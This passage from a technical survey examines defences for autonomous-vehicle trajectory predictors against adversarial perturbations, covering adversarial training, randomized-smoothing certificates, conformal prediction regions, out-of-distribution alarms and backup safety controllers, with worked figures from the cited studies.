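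The second obstacle is that a predictor may learn to ignore histories that keep changing. The researchers showed this with a network that completes a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. After training with adversarial noise, the network ignored the quarter and drew the same digit every time. RobustTraj therefore also trains on the original histories, and penalises the predictor when an altered history greatly changes its internal summary of the scene.

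The third is a loss of accuracy on normal data. To limit it, the researchers added drivable paths that push vehicles forwards, backwards, left or right within their lanes. The table gives AgentFormer's best-of-five ADE on nuScenes, in metres. It has two columns for normal data because the researchers trained a separate version for each perturbation bound.

| Training | No attack (0.5 m version) | 0.5 m attack | No attack (1 m version) | 1 m attack |
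|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.13 | 6.62 |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |

At the 0.5-metre bound, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the normal error by 3%, whereas basic adversarial training raised it by 35%. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, holding the random input fixed provided most of the resistance to attack. The other additions mainly restored accuracy, reducing the normal error from 2.61 to 2.14 metres. The 0.5-metre attack remained effective against RobustTraj, with all five predicted paths missing the true future in 46% of cases, compared with 29% without an attack.

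The 46% improvement is also specific to an attack that could move positions in ways no car could follow. The researchers repeated the test with the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, which limits speed and acceleration. At 0.5 metres, this attack raised the ordinary AgentFormer's error only to 2.62 metres, and RobustTraj reduced that by 18%, to 2.14 metres. At 1 metre, the reduction was 34%. Augmentation with smoothing gave slightly higher errors than ordinary training against this attack, with 2.72 metres compared with 2.62 at the smaller limit and 3.44 compared with 3.34 at the larger. The 26% improvement on Apolloscape therefore does not hold for every predictor and dataset.

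Adversarial training also treats the recorded future as correct for every altered history, so it can train the predictor to ignore a drift that makes a lane change more likely. Few recorded vehicles are about to change lanes, so a predictor could become slower to recognise lane changes while its average error hardly changed. The paper reports average and final errors, miss rates and off-road rates, none of which would reveal this delay.

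The researchers then connected AgentFormer to an MPC planner that kept replanning, and attacked a series of forecasts with a 1-metre bound. The car collided in 10 cases with the ordinary predictor and in none with RobustTraj. In one example, the car still collided when the predictor used augmentation and smoothing. The results show that a better-defended predictor can prevent crashes in simulation, but the paper does not report how many scenes the test covered. If the 10 cases were chosen because the ordinary predictor failed in them, RobustTraj might have failed in others. Even if they are a fair sample, zero crashes in 10 attacks is consistent with a true crash rate of up to 26%.

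### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look better than it is if researchers test it only with attacks designed for an undefended predictor. Suppose a predictor receives a car's position every half-second and forecasts the next six seconds by extending the movement between the last two positions. An attacker can shift each position by up to 0.5 metres to either side. If we ignore the limits on steering, the attacker's best choice is to shift the second-last position to the right and the last one to the left. The car then seems to be moving left at 2 m/s, and the forecast ends 12.5 metres too far left.

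The developer now adds smoothing, which replaces the last position with the average of the last two and the second-last with the average of the last three. The shifts to the right and left cancel out, so the same attack has no effect. But an attacker who knows about the smoothing can shift the third-last position to the right and the last two to the left. The forecast then ends 4.5 metres too far left. Smoothing has reduced the worst error by 64%, although a test with only the old attack would have suggested 100%.

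Some defences also make misleading histories harder for an attacker to find without removing them. Randomness inside the predictor can do this, as can a processing step with no usable gradient. The attacker can respond to randomness by averaging over many draws, and to the missing gradient by substituting a similar step that has one.

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and ran the search for adversarial paths through the smoothing step, so the 26% improvement already accounts for such an attacker. The detector's 88% success rate is less certain to hold, because it appears to come from adversarial paths that were not designed to evade detection. An attacker who knew the detector's rule could search only for paths it would not flag.

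Adversarial training changes only the predictor's parameters, so an attack that uses those parameters already takes the defence into account. A better search might still find histories that mislead the predictor more. RobustTraj tested its defence mainly with the kind of search used in training, extended from two steps to 20, beyond which more steps did little further damage. It did not report results from searches with many different starting points or from attacks that try to make the predictor forecast a particular false manoeuvre.

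### Proving a limit with random noise

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on which attack the researchers try. Despite its name, it makes the history rougher. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the history and add random noise to every coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the predictor on each copy.
3. For each coordinate of each future position, take the median of the outputs.

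Let q(p) be the value below which a share p of the outputs for the original history falls, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. If someone changes the history by a total of at most R, then

q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ median for the changed history ≤ q(Φ(R/σ))

If the noise σ is 0.4 metres and the total change R is 0.2 metres, R/σ is 0.5. Since Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 and Φ(0.5) = 0.691, the new median must lie between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the original outputs. If those percentiles are 0.8 and 1.3 metres to a pedestrian's left, the median will stay between them after any change of that size.

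The bound works because the noisy copies of the original and changed histories overlap heavily. Suppose 69.1% of the copies of the original history produce an output below 1.3 metres. Changing the history by 0.2 metres shifts the distribution of copies by half a standard deviation of the noise. For any network, this shift reduces the share of outputs below 1.3 metres to 50% in the worst case. At least half the new outputs are therefore still below 1.3 metres, and so is their median.

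The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. A limit of 0.2 metres allows one position to shift by 20 centimetres, or eight positions to shift by about 7 centimetres each. This limit is much stricter than allowing every position to move by 20 centimetres. The bound also applies while driving, when the car does not know whether someone has tampered with a history. If the tampering is within R, the median forecast for the true history must lie within the percentiles calculated from the observed history.

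### Stability without accuracy

The guarantee limits how far a forecast can move, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. If the smoothed predictor forecasts that a pedestrian will wait and she crosses, the bound may hold while the car drives towards her. Enormous noise would make the bounds very tight but the forecasts useless, because the smoothed predictor would give nearly the same forecast for every history.

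Smoothing can also leave a predictor no more stable than before. One example is the rule that extends the last half-second of movement for six seconds. Its outputs change in proportion to its inputs, so the random errors cancel and the median is the same as the ordinary forecast. With noise of 0.4 metres, the bound for a total change of 0.2 metres is 3.5 metres either way, and such a change can move the unsmoothed forecast just as far. Smoothing does help when a network overreacts to particular histories, because most of the noisy copies don't trigger the overreaction.

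In their 2026 evaluation, Schumann and colleagues tested how much smoothing helps against drivable attacks. They averaged 20 noisy forecasts instead of taking the median, and did not calculate a guarantee. They added noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering that produced them, and tried three strengths of each. The table shows the setting that improved each predictor most consistently, with noise equivalent to 0.25 metres. Each cell gives the ADE in metres before and after smoothing.

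| Predictor and dataset | Noise added to | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 0.116 → 0.341 | 4.989 → 1.405 | 6.335 → 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 0.473 → 0.471 | 0.663 → 0.637 | 2.057 → 2.020 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls | 0.537 → 0.494 | 0.655 → 0.541 | 0.747 → 0.569 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls | 1.169 → 1.164 | 1.867 → 1.509 | 2.952 → 1.428 |

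Smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s error under the 0.25-metre attack by 72% at the roundabouts but by only 4% in the left-turn data. It also almost tripled the predictor's error without an attack at the roundabouts, which Schumann and colleagues acknowledge as an exception to their conclusion that smoothing does not compromise normal accuracy. Retraining Trajectron++ with noisy controls worked better against the attack, with an error of 0.487 metres, but its error without an attack was still 0.376 metres.

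A poor choice of noise can increase the predictor's error. Strong noise on the controls doubled Trajectron++'s error under attack at the roundabouts, to 10.6 metres. Noise on the positions nearly tripled ADAPT's normal error there. Developers would therefore have to tune the method for each predictor and check it on new data. It is also unclear from the evaluation whether the attacker's search took the smoothing into account, so the improvements may be smaller against an attacker who knows about it.

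### Certified pedestrian forecasts

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, calculated the percentile bound for three pedestrian predictors on ETH/UCY and a similar set of crowd recordings. Each predictor received nine past positions and forecast the next 12, which spanned 4.8 seconds. The certificate covered total changes of up to 0.1 metres.

The noise reduces accuracy, so the researchers passed each noisy copy through a Wiener filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise. The filter reduced noise of 0.40 metres to 0.26 metres. For the predictor EqMotion at a final error of 1.2 metres, it reduced the distance from the forecast to the farthest point of its bound from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. The researchers also tried averaging the forecasts instead of taking the median, but this gave considerably wider bounds. The bound for an average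 requires a minimum and maximum output, so they limited the forecasts to the range seen in training.

| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Largest FDE within the bound | Predicted collisions, smoothed | Collisions the bound cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

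Smoothing reduces accuracy by only 2% to 8% here, but the guarantee is weak. A total change of 10 centimetres could still raise the average final error to about 2 metres. In roughly half the cases, the bound includes a neighbour's position, so the certificate does not rule out a predicted collision.

Bahari and colleagues computed these bounds with noise on one person's history. When they added noise to everyone's history, the distance to the farthest point of EqMotion's bound grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres. When the predictor produced 20 paths, the distance fell to 0.51 metres, but only for the path closest to the true future. A car cannot identify that path in advance, so the smaller bound has no direct use in driving.

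The researchers also present the bounds as guaranteed, unlike those from probabilistic methods. The theorem is exact, but it requires the true percentiles, which they estimated from 100 noisy copies. To be 99% sure of reaching the 69.1st percentile, a developer would have to use about the 80th-smallest of 100 outputs. The bounds in the paper do not include this allowance. More copies would reduce the estimation error but take longer to compute. With 100 copies, a smoothed forecast took less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

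### Certifying closeness to the true path

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something closer to accuracy. They add noise to a recorded history 10,000 times and count how often the forecast stays within a distance s of the path the person then took. From this count, they calculate a value p that the true share almost certainly exceeds. If p is above one half, the certified total change is

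R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if 9,500 of the 10,000 forecasts are close enough, p is about 0.943, and noise of 0.4 metres gives an R of 0.63 metres. After any change up to that size, at least half of the noisy forecasts would still be within s of the true path. Even if all 10,000 are close enough, R cannot exceed about 3.2 times the noise, so certifying larger changes requires more noise.

The weaker version of the test requires only the best of 20 predicted paths to be close, while the stronger version requires practically all of them to be. In one example with noise of 0.3 metres, the predictors Trajectron++ and MID passed the stronger test for total changes of up to 0.73 metres when s was 2 metres. AgentFormer and MemoNet passed only once s was raised to 3 metres, and then only for changes of up to 0.25 and 0.17 metres respectively. The stronger test is harder to pass for predictors designed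 to produce varied paths, even though variety can help a planner.

The main experiments on ETH/UCY measured distance as ADE and set s to 2 metres. That is seven to ten times the original predictors' best-of-20 error, and it allows dangerous mistakes. A pedestrian who waits for two seconds and then crosses at 1.3 m/s is 3.6 metres from the kerb after 4.8 seconds. Her average distance from the kerb over that time is only 1.2 metres, so a forecast that she would stay at the kerb still counts as safe.

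The calculation also needs the true future, so developers can run it on recorded scenes but not in a car on the road. The theorem covers the share of noisy forecasts that are close, but the smoothed predictor returns representative paths chosen from all the noisy forecasts. Those paths may well be close too, but the theorem does not directly prove it.

The effect on accuracy varied by model. Noise of 1 metre reduced Trajectron++'s best-of-20 ADE from 0.29 to 0.26 metres but raised MemoNet's from 0.21 to 0.59. AgentFormer's fell from 0.28 to 0.14 with 0.1 metres of noise and rose to 0.41 with 1 metre. The researchers attribute the improvements to a step that groups the noisy forecasts and discards stray ones.

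### Checking a predictor by sampling

Members of the same group had earlier developed a method meant to verify the predictor without changing it. In *TrajPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) allowed every coordinate of every person's history to change by up to 3 centimetres. A predictor has label robustness if its forecasts stay close to the true future (here, within an ADE of 1 metre), and pure robustness if they stay close to its own original forecasts (here, within 0.5 metres).

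The method draws thousands of random changes, runs the predictor on each and records the error. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the error from the coordinates, and adds a margin wide enough to cover every sample. The largest error under a linear formula is easy to find, because it occurs with each coordinate at one end of its range. If that error plus the margin is below the limit, the predictor passes. If not, the method searches for an actual history that produces an error above the limit. If the search finds one, the predictor fails. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

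The number of samples needed for the guarantee is

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

Here ε is the tolerated share of exceptions rather than a perturbation bound, η is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, T is the number of past positions and N is the number of neighbours. With ε and η at 1% and eight past positions, the guarantee requires 4,321 samples for a person alone and 17,121 for a person with four neighbours. The researchers used a refinement that requires fewer samples.

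A pass means, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of randomly changed histories violate the fitted margin. This guarantee is useful against random measurement errors of this size but weak against an attacker, who can search for the exceptions. Among all the allowed changes to one person's 16 coordinates, only about one in 4 billion shifts every coordinate by more than half the limit in the most harmful direction, so random sampling would almost never find one. The linear formula estimates the error for such changes, but the guarantee does not ensure that the estimate is right.

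The researchers ran gradient attacks on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer and found no violation in any case that had passed. However, AgentFormer failed the test against the true future in most of the 15 cases. In the fitted formulas, the inputs that mattered most were usually the latest positions, and often came from the person's own path rather than a neighbour's.

Fitting the formula took about a second, but collecting the samples took much longer. At the speeds the researchers report, 10,000 samples take about three minutes with Trajectron++, 11 minutes with AgentFormer and 20 hours with MID, so they used fewer samples for MID. *TrajRS* tests the same four predictors with 10,000 noisy copies of each history in its main experiments, so it too is suited to testing before use rather than to driving.

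### How much the guarantees cover

| Method | What it establishes | Size of change | Effect on normal accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues | The median forecast stays within a calculated bound, if the estimated percentiles are right | 0.1 m in total | FDE 2% to 8% higher | 100 forecasts, under 0.1 s |
| *TrajRS* | At least half of the noisy forecasts stay within s of the true path | Varies, up to about 3.2 times the noise | From better to much worse | 10,000 noisy copies in the main tests |
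| *TrajPAC* | At most 1% of random changes violate the fitted margin | 0.03 m per coordinate | None, as the predictor is unchanged | Minutes to hours |
| Schumann and colleagues | No guarantee, only measured errors | Attacks of 0.25 to 1 m per position | From slightly better to far worse | 20 forecasts |

The strictest guarantees cover much smaller changes than most attacks make. An attack that moves each of six Apolloscape positions by 20 centimetres makes a total change of 49 centimetres, about five times the 10 centimetres that Bahari and colleagues certify. Earlier attacks on pedestrian predictors by Saadatnejad and colleagues moved each of D-Pool's input positions by 4.2 centimetres on average, a total of at least 12 centimetres, which also exceeds that limit. Ordinary camera errors can be larger still. *TrajRS* can cover larger changes, but it defines a safe forecast much more loosely.

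None of the three certification studies connected its predictor to a planner. A planner could treat the whole region within the bound as occupied. This would protect against changes in the forecast that the certificate covers, but not against a forecast that was already wrong. In a crowd, the bounds may be too wide for this and could cause the freezing robot problem.

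## Error bounds and alarms for forecasts

A forecast with certified robustness can still be wrong, so a planner also needs a bound on how far off the forecast may be. Developers can draw a region around each forecast that contains the true position with a stated probability. They can also add an alarm that triggers when the car's forecasts have become unreliable.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Among cars it gives a 20% probability of changing lanes, about 20% should do so, and its 95% regions should contain the true position about 95% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a predictor accurate or useful to a planner. If 2% of drivers change lanes, a predictor that gives every driver a 2% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the drivers who will change lanes from those who won't.

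A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong. Conformal prediction can correct it with held-out data, and works with any predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied it to a highway predictor and brought coverage, the share of predicted regions that contained the true position, close to the 95% target.

### Conformal prediction step by step

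1. Set aside K recorded cases that the predictor did not train on.
2. Run the predictor on each and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position at a chosen future moment.
3. Sort these errors and take the one with rank (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the allowed share of misses.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.
5. Make the planner keep the car out of the circles.

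With 99 calibration errors and 95% coverage, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This holds for any network, however irregular its errors.

A planner needs several future positions at once. To have all 12 steps of a forecast inside their circles with 95% probability, a developer can split the 5% allowance into 12 equal parts of about 0.42%. This requires at least 12 / 0.05 − 1 = 239 calibration cases. With exactly 239, each radius is the largest calibration error at that step. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of cases, so the method returns an infinite radius. Another version scales the errors at each step by their typical size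 and keeps only the largest scaled error per scene. It needs only 19 scenes for a finite radius.

The 95% is an average over both calibration sets and situations. About 44% of the possible calibration sets of 99 cases give a radius with true coverage below 95%. Coverage also varies between situations. If nine-tenths of cases are easy and have 98% coverage, the rest can have only 68% and overall coverage is still 95%. The hard cases may well be the turns and crossings where the region is most important for planning.

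Conformal prediction also cannot make up for a poor predictor. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied it to nuScenes forecasts that assumed constant speed and heading. The radius of the prediction region grew from about 1 metre at half a second ahead to about 27 metres at six seconds. In one example the region contained a turn that the forecast had missed, but a circle 54 metres across would block most streets and cause the freezing robot problem.

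### Planning around the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built the regions into an MPC planner. Every plan must satisfy

distance to each forecast position ≥ safety distance + radius

If the agent is within the radius of its forecast position, the car is at least the safety distance from the agent. The car replans at every step, so the guarantee for the whole drive depends only on the regions for one step ahead.

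In the first test, with three simulated pedestrians and 20 steps, the pedestrians stayed inside all their regions in 498 of 500 cases (99.6%). The target was 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary. Some of the excess size comes from splitting the allowance, which covers the worst case for how misses at different steps combine.

The second test used the CARLA simulator, where a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to one of them in 1 of 100 runs, and the researchers present this as confirmation of their 5% limit. However, the test departs from the theorem. The drive had 60 planning steps, but the researchers lacked calibration data and split the 5% allowance over only 30, which lowers the guarantee for the full drive to 90%. They also penalized violations of the distance rule instead of forbidding them, so that the planner would always find a solution.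 The pedestrians followed previously recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

Without that concession, the guarantee holds only while the planner can find a permitted path. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) presents a planner designed to avoid running out of permitted paths, with tighter regions than those of Lindemann and colleagues. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that coverage applies only to the objects and moments in the calculation. It therefore excludes pedestrians whom the sensors miss and the time between those moments. Coverage also does not ensure that the robot can respond.

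A 5% allowance is also large for a car. With 30-second scenes, it permits one failure every ten minutes on average. Most of these failures would not end in a collision. Reducing the allowance to one scene in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration scenes.

### When the premise fails

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Someone who saw all the errors in a shuffled list could only guess which belonged to the new case. Independent recordings of the same kind of traffic meet this condition.

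The calibration errors come from ordinary histories, so an attacker can break coverage by searching for a history that produces an unusually large error. For Trajectron++ at the German roundabouts, a radius calibrated on the ordinary errors would probably be far too small under attack. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a second kind of attack, which leaves coverage intact but makes the prediction sets too large to be of much use. Such an attack could make a robot freeze.

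If no permitted change to the history can raise the error by more than M, adding a margin of M to the radius r restores the coverage. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, lists six methods for limiting an attacker's effect on the error score, including one based on randomized smoothing. The margin can be large. For the smoothed pedestrian predictor EqMotion, Bahari and colleagues' bound for a total change of 10 centimetres extended about 1 metre from the forecast on average, so each radius would grow by about that much.

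A developer can instead calibrate on attacked histories. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives conditions under which this keeps coverage within specified tolerances, but the developer must estimate the real attack's strength in advance. The paper also finds that adversarial training makes prediction sets smaller, while *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work in which it made them larger. Neither result establishes how adversarial training would affect set size for trajectory predictors.

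Changes in traffic can break the premise even without an attacker. A radius calibrated in light traffic may be too small at rush hour. If the developer knows that the change alters the probability of any outcome by at most 3 percentage points, calibrating for 98% coverage still ensures at least 95%. If the change could alter probabilities by 5 points or more, this method gives no finite radius for 95% coverage.

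Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the necessary correction small. Their system observes a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, and uses a generative model to produce artificial calibration data for the observed value. It then enlarges the radius to allow for differences between the artificial data and real behaviour. In simulated crowds, this led to fewer safety violations than Lindemann and colleagues' original method. The guarantee still requires a bound on the remaining difference, which is hard to establish for traffic conditions nobody has recorded.

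### When people react to the car

The car's own behaviour causes the third failure. A larger radius makes the car keep farther from pedestrians, who then behave differently, which calls for a different radius.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the plan gradually. The car starts with a very large radius, and the researchers run the same plan many times to measure the errors. The next radius must be at least

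measured radius + β × change in the plan

where β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. In a test with simulated drones, the starting radius was 8 metres and the measured one about 1.3 metres. Moving directly to 1.3 metres would have ignored the other drones' reaction to the new plan, so the rule reduced the radius only to 3.8 metres. By the fifth update it was about 1 metre.

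In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, contrary to the prediction. Without the correction, the radius stayed at about 0.54 metres and coverage fell from the 90% target to nearly zero. The gradual method kept coverage at the target, with a radius that settled at about 0.78 metres. Near-zero coverage does not mean constant collisions, because this pedestrian was moving out of the car's way. In the drone test, even the methods without a valid guarantee avoided every collision.

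The method would be hard to apply on a real road. The researchers ran the car's plan 1,000 times before each update, but the same encounter can't be repeated 1,000 times in real traffic. It also needs a reliable value for β. If a slight change in the car's speed determines whether a pedestrian crosses or waits, her path shifts by metres and β becomes very large.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the idea of limiting each update's effect and extends it to groups of machines that share the calculation.

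### Regions that widen after a miss

Adaptive conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. It corrects the region as new errors arrive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used the rule

new δ = old δ + γ × (target δ − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the agent was outside its region and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller δ means a higher rank among recent errors, and so a larger radius. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.005, one miss lowers δ by 0.475 percentage points and one hit raises it by 0.025, so it takes 19 hits to undo a miss.

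The rule guarantees that coverage approaches 95% when averaged over a long time. At ten forecasts a second, that still allows 1,800 misses an hour, and these are likely to cluster when traffic suddenly changes and the radius still reflects calmer conditions. In the example, δ takes up to 11 consecutive misses to fall from 5% to zero, when the radius jumps to its maximum. Eleven misses take 1.1 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 16.5 metres. With a larger γ, the region adapts sooner but changes size abruptly.

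The proof also covers only forecasts one step ahead. The system can't check a longer forecast until the predicted moment arrives, which for a three-second forecast is three seconds after it is made.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With a 2.5% allowance, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs in which the planner always found a path. On average, it also passed much closer to the frisbee than with two other methods, which the researchers consider less overcautious. But the planner failed to find a path in 16% of runs, and in 19% with a 5% allowance. If those runs count as failures, the drone succeeded in 83% of all runs at 2.5%, compared with 97% for a simpler method based on a Kalman filter. The researchers attribute the planning failures to sudden changes in region size and suggest adding a backup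 controller.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends the guarantee to several steps ahead, but for errors in a robot's model of its own motion, and the safety guarantee still holds only over the long run. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that several severe violations in a row can put a system in danger faster than the rule adapts. Its own rule considers the severity of violations as well as their frequency, so a near-collision counts for more than a harmless miss, but only after it has happened.

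### Alarms for unfamiliar traffic

An alarm checks whether the predictor is still operating in conditions like those it was trained on, but does not guarantee anything about the next forecast. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that failures in unfamiliar traffic, such as at a snow-covered intersection, are often silent because the forecasts still look plausible and the network's uncertainty estimate does not rise.

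Their detector watches the predictor's recent errors. Large errors alone are not enough for an alarm, because errors in ordinary driving also alternate between calm and difficult periods. On highways the switches are fairly rare, while in crowded streets they happen at most time steps. The detector therefore compares pairs of successive errors with the pattern in the training data, one block at a time, and keeps a running total:

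new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + difference from the usual pattern − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.9. In familiar traffic with a difference of 0.2, the total stays at zero. If the difference rises to 0.5, the total grows by 0.2 per block and passes the threshold after five blocks. With one-second blocks and errors measured over a three-second forecast, the alarm would come about eight seconds after the change. A car at 15 m/s would travel about 120 metres in that time.

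A higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) and *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describe this trade-off and measure it by the worst-case average delay and the average time between false alarms.

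When set to detect 95% of unfamiliar cases, Guo and Su's detector also flagged 24% of familiar ones on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in the most disorderly traffic. The best earlier method they tested flagged 36%, 43% and 51%. The detector suits lasting changes such as snow better than attacks, because a crafted path that misleads a few forecasts could be over before the detector's total reaches the threshold.

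### Alarms for errors that matter to the planner

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) introduces an alarm that ignores harmless errors, such as failing to predict that a neighbouring car will turn away from the ego vehicle.

The planner already calculates a cost for each of many sampled futures. When the predicted moment arrives, the alarm calculates the cost of what actually happened and goes off if it ranks among the highest predicted costs. This check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Suppose the developer counts the worst 5% of predicted costs as failures and draws 59 samples. If the alarm goes off only when the actual cost reaches the highest sample, the probability of a false alarm is below 5%. Lowering the threshold to the seventh highest sample keeps the probability of a missed failure below 5%, but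 the proof cannot give a strong limit on both probabilities at once.

Farid and colleagues tested the alarm on 2,568 forecast periods from the nuPlan driving dataset, with forecasts from Trajectron++. They had labelled 3.5% of the periods by hand as containing a dangerous prediction error. The table shows the best setting for several types of alarm.

| What triggers the alarm | False alarms | Missed failures |
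|---|---|---|
| Cost much higher than predicted (Farid and colleagues) | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Short time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Collision possible if the other driver acts as badly as possible | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Movement that the predictor considered unlikely | 45.9% | 24.5% |

At these rates, even the best alarm would give about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones, because dangerous errors were rare. The researchers chose each best setting on the same data they used to measure the rates, so the rates may be worse on other data. When they used the formula to choose the setting instead, the version meant to miss fewer than 5% of failures missed 13.9%. In the theorem, a failure is a cost in the top 5%, whereas the people who labelled the data judged danger differently.

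The alarm would probably also miss conflicts that are predicted but don't occur, such as the one in the hard-brake attack that makes the car brake unnecessarily. The alarm goes off when the real cost is higher than predicted, which happens when the predictor misses a conflict, but a false conflict makes the real cost lower than predicted. To detect false conflicts, it would also have to check for costs much lower than predicted.

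### What the car should do when warned

The right response depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Emergency braking at every alarm would expose the car to rear-end collisions. Slowing down gently does little harm if the alarm is false and helps considerably if it is real. With braking at 6 m/s², reducing speed from 15 to 12 m/s shortens the stopping distance from 18.75 to 12 metres. Farid and colleagues' detector identifies the agent that set off the alarm, so the planner could also leave more room around that agent or prepare for more of its possible paths. An attacker who knows how the alarm works could set it off deliberately, which is another reason to keep the first response mild.

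If an alarm persists, the car should switch to a different way of driving, because slowing down while using the same unreliable forecasts may not be enough. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal regions for familiar conditions with a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar ones. The fallback can help only if it does not rely on the forecast that set off the alarm and takes over while the car still has room to slow down or stop.

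## Safety checks that do not depend on the forecast

A fallback controller needs a way to judge safety when forecasts become unreliable. The usual proposal is to let the learned predictor guide ordinary driving and place a simpler safety layer between the planner and the controls. This layer uses limits on what other agents can do, such as the hardest braking they could apply, instead of estimates of where they will probably go. It rejects any plan that would leave the ego vehicle without an escape maneuver under those limits. A wrong forecast may still make the car slow or jerky, but it should not cause the kinds of collision the layer covers as long as other agents stay within the limits.

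### Switching to a backup

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) traces the basic design, called Simplex, to process control in the late 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A primary controller does the normal work and may be too complex to verify. A backup controller continuously calculates a safe response. When a monitor detects that the system is about to violate its safety limits, a switch transfers control to the backup. In an automated car, the primary controller would include the predictor and planner, while the backup might simply brake the car in its lane.

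The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car can travel another 4.5 metres before it starts braking, so the monitor must switch to the backup with at least 23.25 metres left.

Engineers disagree about how much they must prove in advance. Some thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that they need not prove anything about the primary controller. Others check each backup plan while the system runs and keep the latest one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that these runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16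 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for deciding when a situation is dangerous and how the car must respond. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

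minimum distance = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − w² / (2 × B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, w is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the ego vehicle's response time. The ego vehicle may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

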